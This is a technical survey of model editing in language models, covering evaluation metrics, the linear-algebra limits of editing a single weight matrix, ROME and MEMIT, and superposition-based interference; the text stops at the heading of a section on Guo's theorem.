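# Impossibility results for editing neural networks: can an edit succeed without disturbing unrelated behaviour?

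## What model editing asks for and what a proof of impossibility would have to show

Model editing aims to change how a trained neural network responds to one kind of input without changing the rest of its behaviour. The network is usually a large language model, which predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the edit usually replaces a single fact. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, explain that editing is needed because facts change after training, deployed models produce false statements, and retraining the whole network for each correction is prohibitively expensive. Several papers claim to prove that an edit cannot succeed without disturbing something else. Others prove guarantees that seem to show it can. Whether these results conflict depends on how each paper defines an edit, success and disturbance.

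### One edit and four prompts

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a change of prime minister as its example. A model trained in 2019 might give "Theresa May" a higher probability than "Boris Johnson" as the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". An editor, the procedure that makes the change, receives this question and the new answer. Four prompts can then test the result.

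| Prompt | Relation to the edit | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | the edited prompt | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the UK PM? | a rephrasing | Boris Johnson |
| Who is the prime minister of Canada? | a neighbouring fact | whatever the model answered before |
| A school arithmetic problem | an unrelated task | whatever the model answered before |

In the last two rows, the edited model must give its old answer, even if that answer is wrong. If the model had the wrong name for Canada, a perfectly local edit leaves that name unchanged.

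Three criteria follow. Write *f* for the model before the edit and *f′* for the model after it. Let *E* be the set of edited prompts with their new answers, *N* the rephrasings with the same new answers, and *O* a set of unrelated prompts. In the form that Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, give them, the criteria are:

$$\text{edit success}=\Pr_{(x,y)\in E}\big[\arg\max_a f'(a\mid x)=y\big]$$

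$$\text{generalisation}=\Pr_{(x,y)\in N}\big[\arg\max_a f'(a\mid x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{locality}=\Pr_{x\in O}\big[f'(x)=f(x)\big]$$

Each is a fraction between 0 and 1. Papers also call edit success "reliability" or "efficacy", and locality "specificity". Mitchell and colleagues use "edit success" for the average over the edited prompt and its rephrasings together, so their figure can't be compared with a plain reliability score. They also measure locality on a continuous scale, as the average over *O* of the KL divergence between *f* and *f′*. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, so it detects shifts in probability that don't change the top answer. Ren and colleagues add a fourth criterion, whether the logical consequences of the new fact follow.

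### How benchmarks score the criteria

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a widely used benchmark of 21,919 deliberately false facts, each with about two rephrasings and ten neighbouring prompts. One of the paper's edits changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, and it counts as a success if the model then gives "medicine" a higher probability than "physics". The neighbouring prompts are about other subjects who share the old answer, so "physics" should still be more probable for them. On GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on every edit and on 87.9% of rephrasings, but the model was right on only 40.4% of neighbouring prompts, down from 78.1% before editing. Limiting the size of the weight change raised that score to 70.3% but lowered success on rephrasings to 48.7%.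 Meng and colleagues therefore combine the three scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

Such comparisons overstate how often edits succeed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many tests feed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while it produces the later ones (teacher forcing), then cut the output at the correct length. The average success rate under such tests was about 96%. When six editors were used to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers and the edited model had to write its answers unaided, the average was 38.5%. For the editor GRACE, the rate fell from 98.3% to 1.2%, mainly because the model added false material after the right answer.

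Many benchmarks score locality by comparing the edited model's answers with a reference answer instead of with the unedited model's answers. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 locality questions from the ZsRE benchmark to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its answers agreed with the reference on about a third of them. On the rest, the teacher-forced token score was still 37.6%, because teacher forcing supplies the early tokens of the reference answer, which often make the later ones easy to predict. Such a score mixes damage from the edit with errors and fluency the model already had. Liu and colleagues propose directly measuring the distance between the unedited model *f* and the edited model *f′*, which is also what a theorem about collateral change needs.

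The choice of unrelated prompts matters at least as much. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested MEMIT, an editor that writes many facts into the weights at once. The edited models favoured the newly inserted answer over the correct one in 70 to 75% of cases when asked about a different property of the edited subject, compared with 18 to 21% when asked about the edited property of a different subject. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts are of the second kind, so they miss most of this spillover. Changing the protected set *O* can even reverse the result. *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (2026) studies edits to models that rank candidate facts by learned vectors. One editing method damaged none of 300 cases under the narrowest *O*, but 262 of the same 300 when *O* included other facts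 with the same relation.

General ability, meaning performance on broad tests, is another separate quantity, and it can evidently stay nearly unchanged when a model loses most of its answers on a locality set. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an existing method, UltraEdit. Locality ended at 6.4%, while the average over five broad benchmarks fell only from 62.1 to 60.8.

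### A feed-forward layer as a memory

Most of the theory concerns one component. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention part moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward part as

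$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\phi(xK^{\top})\,V$$

and read it in three steps. The layer takes the inner product of the input *x* with every row of *K*, and each row acts as a key, a pattern to match. The function φ, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero, turns these matches into coefficients. The output is the sum of the rows of *V*, the values, each weighted by its coefficient. In a 16-layer model the human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern behind each of 160 sampled keys, such as text that ends with a range of times. But a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value. One row does not hold one fact.

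Meng and colleagues define keys and values differently, and most later work on editing follows them. They take only the second matrix, *W*, and treat the whole vector of coefficients as a single key *k*. The value is the output vector *Wk*. A fact is then a pair (*k*, *v*) with *Wk* ≈ *v*, and it is stored across the entire matrix. This is a linear associative memory, and "key" and "value" have this sense from here on.

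An edit replaces *W* with *W* + Δ so that the edited key *k*∗ returns a new value. Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME, computes Δ by a formula. Every other key *k* now returns *Wk* + Δ*k*, where Δ*k* is the interference. Linear algebra determines whether Δ*k* can be zero for all the other keys while Δ*k*∗ is not.

It is less certain how well real networks fit this picture. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *MLPs are Hebbians* that, under a mild condition on its features, a feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a sum of stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the input. Because this holds for any weights that meet the condition, trained or random, it justifies describing the layer this way but is not evidence that training stores facts there one by one.

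### Three kinds of editor

Some editing methods change the model's weights. Fine-tuning continues training on the new answer. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, trains small auxiliary networks that convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change. Locate-then-edit methods (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) use a formula to compute the change to certain layers.

Gated editors leave the original weights frozen and add a part that acts only on recognised inputs. In HoReN, Fang and colleagues attach a table of stored keys to one layer. For each prompt, the system forms a query vector from the layer's activations and finds the closest stored key. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the system adds the matching stored value to the layer's output; otherwise the output is unchanged. Most of the difficulty then lies in detection rather than in changing the weights, because the detector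 has to accept rephrasings of the edited prompts and reject all other inputs.

A third approach puts the correction into the prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a retriever to assemble short examples that state the new fact, rephrase it, or restate a neighbouring fact that should stay the same.

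Not everyone counts all of these as editing. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) classes retrieval as augmentation, while Ren and colleagues include external memory as one of four families. The label matters little to an operator who wants the system to output the right name, but it matters a good deal when deciding what a theorem covers, because a proof about the matrix Δ does not apply to a system that has no Δ.

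### The trade-off frontier

Editors usually contain a dial. Liu and colleagues write the common objective as the error on the edited facts plus λ times the change on a sample of other facts, and a larger λ buys locality at the expense of the edit. Turning the dial traces a curve for one method. The trade-off frontier is the best that any method in a stated class *M* can do:

$$F_M(s)=\sup\{\text{locality}(m): m\in M,\ \text{edit success}(m)\ge s\}$$

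The frontier can also be drawn with generalisation in place of edit success. A proof of impossibility shows that the frontier stays below 1 at the desired level of success.

Experiments measure what existing editors achieve, which is only a lower bound on what is possible. KLOD is a form of fine-tuning that stops pushing the new answer once it reaches a set probability and penalises shifts among the other tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Jeong and colleagues raised CounterFact locality from 1.9% to 44.8% over a close competitor at the same edit success, but generalisation fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, which suggests a trade-off. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same method improved both scores, so the competitor there had been well short of the best achievable results. Similarly, an earlier retriever, rewarded for edit success alone, had learned to discard the examples that protect neighbouring facts.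 Wang and colleagues raised edit success from 87.1% to 91.1% and retention of neighbours from 41.0% to 63.4%, with a small loss on rephrasings. Establishing a limit therefore takes a proof, because a better editor might exist even if every known one scores poorly.

### What a claim of impossibility has to specify

The first thing to establish is which class of editors a claim covers. It may cover one algorithm, all possible changes to one linear layer, all functions of the vector that some layer computes, or all programs of a given size. If one class contains another, a proof that no editor in the larger class succeeds also applies to the smaller one, while an editor that succeeds in the smaller class shows that success is possible in the larger one. So a theorem that no change to one matrix is harmless and a theorem that some gated edit is harmless can both be true.

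The claim must also specify whether exact or approximate success is impossible. Zero interference is a strict requirement, because a model's answer depends only on which candidate scores highest. Garcia and colleagues call the gap between the right value's score and a competitor's the margin. Interference too small to close the margin changes numbers inside the network but not the answer. Even if a theorem rules out Δ*k* = 0, an edit may therefore leave all the model's other answers unchanged.

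Then there is the way of adding up damage. Suppose an edit touches *n* unrelated facts, with damage measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

- every fact suffers damage 1/*n*: average 1/*n*, total 1, worst case 1/*n*;
- one fact suffers damage 1 and the rest none: average 1/*n*, total 1, worst case 1.

As *n* grows, the average damage per fact goes to zero on both lines, while the total stays at 1. On the second line, a fact is lost however large the model becomes. Least-squares methods square the damage to each fact before adding it up, which makes the total go to zero on the first line but leaves it at 1 on the second.

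The number of edits matters too, as does whether they are made in one batch or in sequence. Yang and colleagues found that average success under free generation fell to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits, so a guarantee for a single edit may be little evidence of how a deployed system will behave. It also matters whether the claim covers every possible set of edits or only typical ones. Even if a proof shows that an editor fails on some awkward combination of facts, the editor may still work on nearly all the combinations that people request.

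The analysis by Ren and colleagues, whose subtitle includes the phrase "theoretical limits", shows why these details matter. It covers only changes to weights. They prove that if a change of size ε is in a direction in which a layer's activations normally vary very little, the change is large relative to that normal variation. They set no minimum for ε, and they say they do not assume that edits concentrate in such directions, though they did measure large relative changes after real edits. The theorem therefore identifies a fragility but leaves open whether a better-aimed edit could avoid it.

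For people who maintain deployed models, the remedy depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies only to changes to weights, an operator can put corrections in a gate or a retrieved text instead, though every query will then need a lookup. If it applies to every program of a given size, changing editors will not help, and the operator must either add storage or choose what to lose. How much testing can reveal depends on how damage is measured. In the second line of the example with a million facts, a random check of 1,000 facts has a 0.1% chance of finding the one that the edit destroyed. That is poor assurance if an edit meant to remove private data or a harmful bias destroyed a fact that somebody relied on.

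## Editing a single linear layer: when a perfect edit exists and the least damage otherwise

For changes to a single weight matrix, linear algebra settles whether an edit can leave other facts alone, and if it can't, how much it must disturb them. The layer returns the value *Wk* for a key *k*. Write *k*ₑ for the edited key, *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ for the keys of the facts to preserve, and δ for the difference between the new value and the old one. A perfect edit is a change Δ to *W* that satisfies

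$$\Delta k_e=\delta\neq 0,\qquad \Delta k_j=0\ \text{ for } j=1,\dots,n.$$

### When a perfect edit exists

A perfect edit exists if and only if *k*ₑ lies outside the span of the preserved keys, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals *k*ₑ.

Suppose *k*ₑ lies in the span, so that *k*ₑ = Σ *a*ⱼ*k*ⱼ for some numbers *a*ⱼ. Then Δ*k*ₑ = Σ *a*ⱼΔ*k*ⱼ, because matrix multiplication is linear. If every preserved value stays the same, each term on the right is zero, so Δ*k*ₑ is zero and the edit doesn't change the layer's output for *k*ₑ.

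Now suppose that *k*ₑ lies outside the span. Subtract from *k*ₑ its orthogonal projection onto the span and call the remainder *u*. This remainder is not zero, it is orthogonal to every preserved key, and its inner product with *k*ₑ is |*u*|². The change

$$\Delta=\frac{\delta\,u^{\top}}{|u|^{2}}$$

therefore gives zero for every preserved key and δ for the edited one. No smaller change would do. Any perfect edit gives zero for the projection, so it must give δ for *u* alone, which requires a norm of at least |δ|/|*u*|. If *k*ₑ is only just outside the span, *u* is short and the change to the weights is huge.

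Whether the condition holds depends mostly on how much one wants to protect. In GPT-2 XL a key has 6,400 dimensions. Someone who wants to protect only 1,000 listed facts can expect to find a perfect edit, because 1,000 keys span at most 1,000 dimensions. But editors usually try to protect everything the model knows, which they represent by a large sample of keys. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that the standard recipe for MEMIT samples about 44 million keys per layer, although about 12,800 gave nearly the same editing results on GPT-2 XL. They also point out that the editing formula inverts a matrix, which requires as many independent keys as there are dimensions. These keys span the whole space, so no edit can be perfect with respect to all of them.

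The condition also fails when an edited fact and a preserved fact share a key, which is common. ROME and MEMIT read the key at the last token of the subject's name. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) notes that this key depends only on the subject and the text before it. The prompts "France has its capital in" and "France has as its president" therefore produce the same key at "France", so changing the value for one prompt makes the same change for the other.

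### The least damage when no perfect edit exists

When *k*ₑ lies inside the span, the natural next step is to make the interference as small as possible. Measure it by the total squared change in the preserved values, and let *C* be the sum of *kk*ᵀ over the preserved keys:

$$D(\Delta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\Delta k_j|^2,\qquad C=\sum_{j=1}^{n}k_jk_j^{\top}.$$

Assume that the preserved keys span the whole space, so that *C* has an inverse. (If they don't, the pseudoinverse does the same job for any *k*ₑ inside their span.) The least damage that a full edit can do is

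$$D_{\min}=\frac{|\delta|^2}{q},\qquad q=k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e .$$

The proof takes one row *r* of Δ at a time. The row must satisfy *rk*ₑ = δᵢ, where δᵢ is the matching entry of δ, and it contributes *rCr*ᵀ to the damage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\delta_i^2=\big(rC^{1/2}\,C^{-1/2}k_e\big)^2\le\big(rCr^{\top}\big)\,q .$$

Adding up the rows gives |δ|² ≤ *D*(Δ)·*q*, which is the bound. The two sides are equal when every row is a multiple of (*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ, and the condition Δ*k*ₑ = δ then fixes the multiples:

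$$\Delta=\frac{\delta\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}}{q}.$$

This is the rank-one formula behind ROME. Every row of the matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

The number *q* is the smallest possible sum of squared weights when *k*ₑ is written as a weighted sum of preserved keys. When many preserved keys point in roughly the direction of *k*ₑ, small weights are enough, so *q* is small and the edit does more damage. The damage is smaller when the preserved keys have only small components in that direction. For *n* preserved keys with *d* dimensions, the average of *k*ⱼᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ over those keys is *d*/*n*, so edits tend to do more damage as a layer holds more facts per dimension.

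The formula also gives the damage to each fact separately. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, write it as

$$\Delta k_j=p(k_e,k_j)\,\delta,\qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}.$$

All the interference lies along δ, and only its sign and size differ from fact to fact. If a fact has a positive coefficient, its output moves in the direction that produces the new answer for the edited subject. This is probably one reason leaks so often consist of the new answer appearing for other subjects.

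*Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that, once the new value is fixed, an edit can't do better by steering the damage into output directions that matter less to the model's answers. The proof allows several edited keys at once and counts errors in some output directions more heavily than in others. This weighting doesn't affect the best update, which depends only on the keys and the required changes in value.

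In a two-dimensional example, the keys to preserve are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the key to edit is (1, 1)/√2, and its value is a single number that should rise by δ = 1. Here *C* is the identity matrix and *q* = 1, so the least total squared damage is 1. The first row below is the update that achieves it.

| Update Δ | Change at the edited key | Change at (1, 0) | Change at (0, 1) | Total squared damage |
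|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1.41, 0) | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.35, 0.35) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The update (1.41, 0) does twice the squared damage of the least-squares update, but all of it is to one fact. If each old answer stays correct under a change of up to 0.5, this update makes one answer wrong, while the least-squares update makes both wrong. If each stays correct under a change of up to 0.8, the least-squares update makes neither wrong. The formula minimises the sum of squared changes, not the number of wrong answers, so which update is better depends on how much each answer can change and still be correct.

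### Writing only part of an edit

The last row of the table makes half of the requested change and does a quarter of the damage. This holds in general. To move the value by *s*δ instead of δ, replace δ with *s*δ in the formula, and the least damage becomes

$$D(s)=s^2\,\frac{|\delta|^2}{q},\qquad 0\le s\le 1 .$$

Here *s* is the fraction of the intended change in value that the edit writes, not the fraction of edits that succeed. The least possible damage grows smoothly, in proportion to *s*², so the first tenth of an edit causes 1% of the full damage and the last tenth causes 19%.

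A model's answer, by contrast, changes abruptly when the new answer's score overtakes the old one's. Suppose the old answer leads by 2 points before the edit, the new answer leads by 6 after the full edit, and the scores change linearly in between. The answer flips at *s* = 0.25, where the damage is only a sixteenth of the full amount. Increasing *s* further widens the new answer's lead but doesn't change the answer.

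Existing editors seem to go well past this point. Meng and colleagues found that after ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability was on average 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested how exact the written value must be by adding random noise to it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and recording the largest noise at which the model still reliably gave the new answer. This "tolerance radius" averaged 92.9 for isolated edits, but only 23.3 when one value had to produce several new facts about the same subject. These figures show that the value need not be exact, but they don't locate the point where the answer flips, because random noise is a gentler test than shrinking the edit straight back towards the old value.

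However, the key of a rephrased prompt differs a little from *k*ₑ, so the layer's output for it may change by only part of the intended amount. An edit that barely flips the answer on the edited prompt could then fail on the rephrasing, so some of the apparent excess helps the edit generalise.

### Damage to inputs outside the sample

The formula protects only the keys included in *C*. For example, suppose the preserved keys in three dimensions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the edited key is (1, 1, 0.1)/√2.01, again with δ = 1. The edited key lies slightly outside the plane of the preserved keys, so a perfect edit exists. The only such edit is Δ = (0, 0, 14.2), which leaves both preserved values unchanged, so the damage is zero.

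The norm of this update is about 14 times that of the least-squares update in the two-dimensional example. If an unsampled input has a third component of 0.1, the update moves its value by about 1.4, which is more than the edit itself. Adding (0, 0, 0.1) to the preserved keys rules out a perfect edit. The formula then gives an update that moves each of the three preserved values by 0.47, for a total squared damage of 0.67. The earlier update, which was perfect on the original two keys, does squared damage of 2.01 on these three. A measured damage of zero may therefore mean only that the sampled inputs missed the direction in which the update does damage.

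Kwon and colleagues found something similar in real models. Editing methods usually estimate *C* from Wikipedia text, which contains little mathematics or code. After 2,000 such MEMIT edits, OLMo-2-Instruct scored 35.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 14.0% on a coding test. With keys from the model's original training mixture, it scored 48.5% and 23.8%, but its generalisation score fell from 44.3% to 38.6%. The training text isn't public for most deployed models, so Kwon and colleagues propose estimating *C* from text that the model generates itself, starting from one random token.

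The same imbalance can affect rephrased prompts. The factor *C*⁻¹ magnifies directions in which the sampled keys vary little, because changing the layer along those directions has little effect on its outputs for the sampled keys. A rephrased prompt may differ from the edited one in such a direction. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the keys of rephrased prompts were very similar to the original keys (cosine similarity 0.88 to 0.92). Yet the values that the update wrote for them differed from the intended ones by 26.1 on average, more than the tolerance radius of 23.3 for several facts about one subject. Replacing *C* with the identity matrix reduced the difference to 17.4.

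They argue that this replacement is safe because keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.04. This is a reasonable assumption for a few edits, but the theorem shows that replacing *C* with another matrix cannot reduce the total damage to the keys in *C*, and small overlaps with millions of keys may add up.

### ROME and MEMIT

The mathematics is much older than language models. Constrained least squares is a textbook problem, and the linear associative memory dates from 1972. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which adapts for GPT models a method that Bau and others used in 2020 to rewrite image generators.

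ROME first obtains *k*ₑ by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random prefixes. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the new answer likely, while penalising changes to the model's completion of "[subject] is a". Finally, it applies the rank-one formula once, with *C* estimated from Wikipedia. Meng and colleagues' derivation assumes that *W* is already the best least-squares fit to the stored facts. The proof above doesn't need this assumption, because it compares each value with what the layer returned before the edit, whether or not that was correct.

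On CounterFact, ROME succeeded on essentially every edit to GPT-2 XL and on 96.4% of rephrasings. The edited model still gave the right answer the higher probability on 75.4% of neighbouring prompts, slightly fewer than before the edit but far more than after ordinary fine-tuning.

Some single ROME edits nevertheless ruined the whole model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced most of these collapses to an avoidable mismatch between the published formula and the released code. The formula's denominator is *q*, which is always positive, but the code combined two versions of the subject's key, one averaged over prefixes and one without a prefix, and their product could come close to zero. On GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the edits that ruined the model and 9.60 in normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity,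 a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 69 to about 26,000. When the averaged key was used throughout, the highest perplexity after an edit was 71. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports the same mismatch and a similar repair.

In GPT-2 XL, almost all the affected subjects were the first token of their prompt, where keys look very different from keys elsewhere. The repaired edits therefore succeeded on only 5.2% of these prompts. Success rose to 100% when Yang and colleagues put a random prefix in front of the prompt at test time as well.

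ROME makes one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to make thousands together. As *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, that many exact constraints would probably conflict or damage the model severely, so MEMIT adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimises the sum. With the edited keys as the columns of *K*₁ and the required changes as the columns of *R*, the update is

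$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\big(C+K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

For a single edited key this is simply ROME's update multiplied by

$$s=\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

MEMIT thus picks a point on the parabola. In the two-dimensional example, *q* is 1, so MEMIT would write half of the edit and do a quarter of the full edit's damage. To form *C*, MEMIT multiplies the average of *kk*ᵀ by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old facts count. Raising this constant lowers *q* and therefore the fraction of the edit that MEMIT writes.

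MEMIT makes up for the shortfall by editing several layers in turn, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The edit to the first layer is meant to supply a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until the last is meant to supply all that remains. Because damage grows with the square of the edit, splitting the edit across layers can reduce the total damage. Six similar layers that each write a sixth of the edit would together do a sixth of the squared damage, provided that their effects on a preserved fact are unrelated. If all six shift the fact in the same direction, their effects add up and splitting the edit does not reduce the damage.

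With 10,000 edits to GPT-J on the zsRE benchmark, MEMIT succeeded on 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of rephrasings. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. After ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited prompts and 0.9% on the unrelated questions. The score for unrelated questions counts only correct answers, and the unedited model gave few of them, so the score is weak evidence that an edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

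Current work still uses the same objective. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, weight the errors for new and old facts separately. The solution becomes an exact edit like ROME's as the weight on new facts goes to infinity, and a null-space edit like AlphaEdit's as the weight on old facts goes to infinity. If the preserved keys span the whole space, the null-space edit leaves the layer unchanged.

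They also derive an update that processes edits one by one and produces the same weights as a single batch, apart from rounding errors. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down after about 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. For this objective, then, the extra damage from sequential editing comes from the algorithms and is not mathematically necessary.

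### Which facts a rank-one edit damages

The theorem predicts that an edit will most disturb facts whose keys resemble the edited key, especially those that share it. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested ROME on models whose knowledge they controlled completely. They generated two sets of artificial facts linking 200 entities by 50 relations. Every link was equally likely in one set, while in the other a few entities had many links and most had few, as in real data. They trained small GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers on these facts, written as three-token sentences (subject, relation, object). The models learned about 99% of the facts, and each edit then replaced the object of one fact.

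ROME gave the new answer on at least 95% of the edited prompts. Every model kept at least 99% of its answers on other facts with the same relation, but between 17% and 57% on other facts about the same subject. Ye and colleagues' measurements of MEMIT on ordinary language models show a similar but smaller imbalance.

The design of the experiment makes this result almost inevitable. The subject always comes before the relation, so the key at the subject's position can't depend on the relation, and all facts about a subject under the same name share one key. No change to that matrix could have separated them, whatever the formula. The shared key also explains why, in the more realistic set of facts, edits to subjects with more links reduced the model's accuracy more, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. A subject with more links has more facts that depend on the same value.

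The size of the interference doesn't fully explain which answers change. In the 24-layer model with the realistic facts, Takahashi and colleagues measured an average push of 5.9 on facts with the same subject and 4.7 on facts with the same relation. Despite these similar pushes, only 17% of the same-subject answers survived, compared with 99.8% of the same-relation answers. Within the same-subject group, the facts that changed tended to have relations whose vectors resembled the edited relation's. Later layers, which the theorem doesn't describe, evidently affect which pushes change an answer. The models are also small, each name is a single token, and ROME is the only editor in the study, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to large models even if the pattern does.

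### What the theorem leaves out

The bound applies to the values that one layer returns, for a fixed δ and a fixed set of keys. An editor can avoid it by relaxing any of these conditions. If several values would produce the new answer, choosing the one closest to the old value reduces the damage in proportion to |δ|². An editor can also let the values change. *CrispEdit* (2026) requires only that the model's loss, its average error on a set of examples, stay within a small tolerance, so internal values can otherwise change freely.

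Adding nonlinear parameters helps more. In the two-dimensional example, every linear edit does squared damage of at least 1. Suppose the layer gains one extra unit that adds the two components of the key, subtracts 1.2, and outputs zero if the result is negative. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the sum is 1, so the unit outputs zero. For the edited key the sum is 1.41, so the unit outputs 0.21. Multiplying this output by 4.67 and adding it to the layer's value completes the edit with no damage to either preserved key. One such unit is enough whenever a flat boundary separates *k*ₑ from all the preserved keys, which is often possible even when *k*ₑ lies inside their span. However, the unit will also respond to any unsampled input on the same side of the boundary as *k*ₑ.

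Even a nonlinear unit fails when an edited prompt and a preserved prompt share the same key, because a function can't return two results for one input. For those facts, the problem is where the edit acts. At the word "France", the model hasn't yet processed the words that show whether the prompt is about the capital or the president. An edit that acts a few tokens later, after the model has processed those words, can distinguish the two prompts.

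## The superposition theorem and its budget of thirteen edits

Whether a change to one weight matrix can be harmless depends on how the stored keys are arranged. Two works argue that the arrangement in language models makes harmless edits impossible. Hu and colleagues' *Knowledge in Superposition* argues this for edits made with ROME's formula and measures the overlap between keys in eleven models. A 2026 doctoral thesis by Dongxin Guo presents a theorem about every possible change to the matrix and sets a budget of about thirteen edits, after which the operator should retrain.

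Both start from superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and the network represents it as a direction in its activation space. A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually orthogonal directions, so with more features than dimensions, some of the features' directions must overlap.

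### The interference coefficient

The coefficient *p*(*k*ₑ, *k*ⱼ) gives the share of an edit's change δ that leaks to fact *j*. Hu and colleagues interpret it by "whitening" the keys, which means multiplying each one by *C*^(−1/2). This shrinks the directions in which the sampled keys are large and stretches those in which they are small, until the sample is spread equally in all directions. In terms of the whitened keys,

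$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{\tilde k_e^{\top}\tilde k_j}{|\tilde k_e|^{2}},\qquad \tilde k=C^{-1/2}k .$$

The coefficient is 0 if the whitened keys are orthogonal, and fact *j* then keeps its value. It is 1 if the keys are identical, and the value of fact *j* then changes by the full δ. After *K* edits made one after another, fact *j* has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i .$$

The same sum applies to facts written in earlier edits. Each edit is subject to interference from all the edits made after it, so the last edit has none.

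Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing requires keys that are orthogonal in the whitened space, and that superposition is therefore the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail. This is correct for ROME's formula with a given *C*, but lossless linear editing in general requires only that the edited key lie outside the span of the preserved keys. The two conditions agree if *C* is the sum over exactly the keys in question, because whitening then makes any linearly independent keys orthogonal, however much they overlapped before. They differ when *C* comes from other text, as it does in practice.

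### How much real keys overlap

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap on 128 CounterFact facts that all their models complete correctly. They computed *p* for every pair of facts in models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B, estimating *C* from Wikipedia. Every layer of every model had nonzero coefficients between different facts. Most were close to zero and their average was about zero, but the distribution had a long tail of large values.

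Hu and colleagues measure superposition by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, which they take to mean that larger models store facts with less overlap. But kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so if every coefficient were ten times larger, the interference would be ten times worse and the kurtosis would be the same. The individual coefficients are better evidence. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

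In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs have a coefficient of 1.00, and the next largest coefficient is only 0.13. One pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, so an edit there that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French would do the same to Bukovsky's. Another is Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1. The two names in each pair apparently end in the same token ("ovsky", "1"). GPT-J runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer side by side, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token, and a shared final token would make the two keys identical. This explanation is simpler than Hu and colleagues' suggestion that the model treats such facts alike because they are closely related. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers, where the key also reflects the earlier words, so these pairs are extreme cases.

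The measurements show that ROME's formula would disturb these facts, but not that every edit must. With only 128 facts, a different update could normally change one and leave the values of the other 127 exactly as they were, unless some of the keys coincide. A theorem about all edits therefore has to count all the stored keys, not just these 128.

### Guo's theorem

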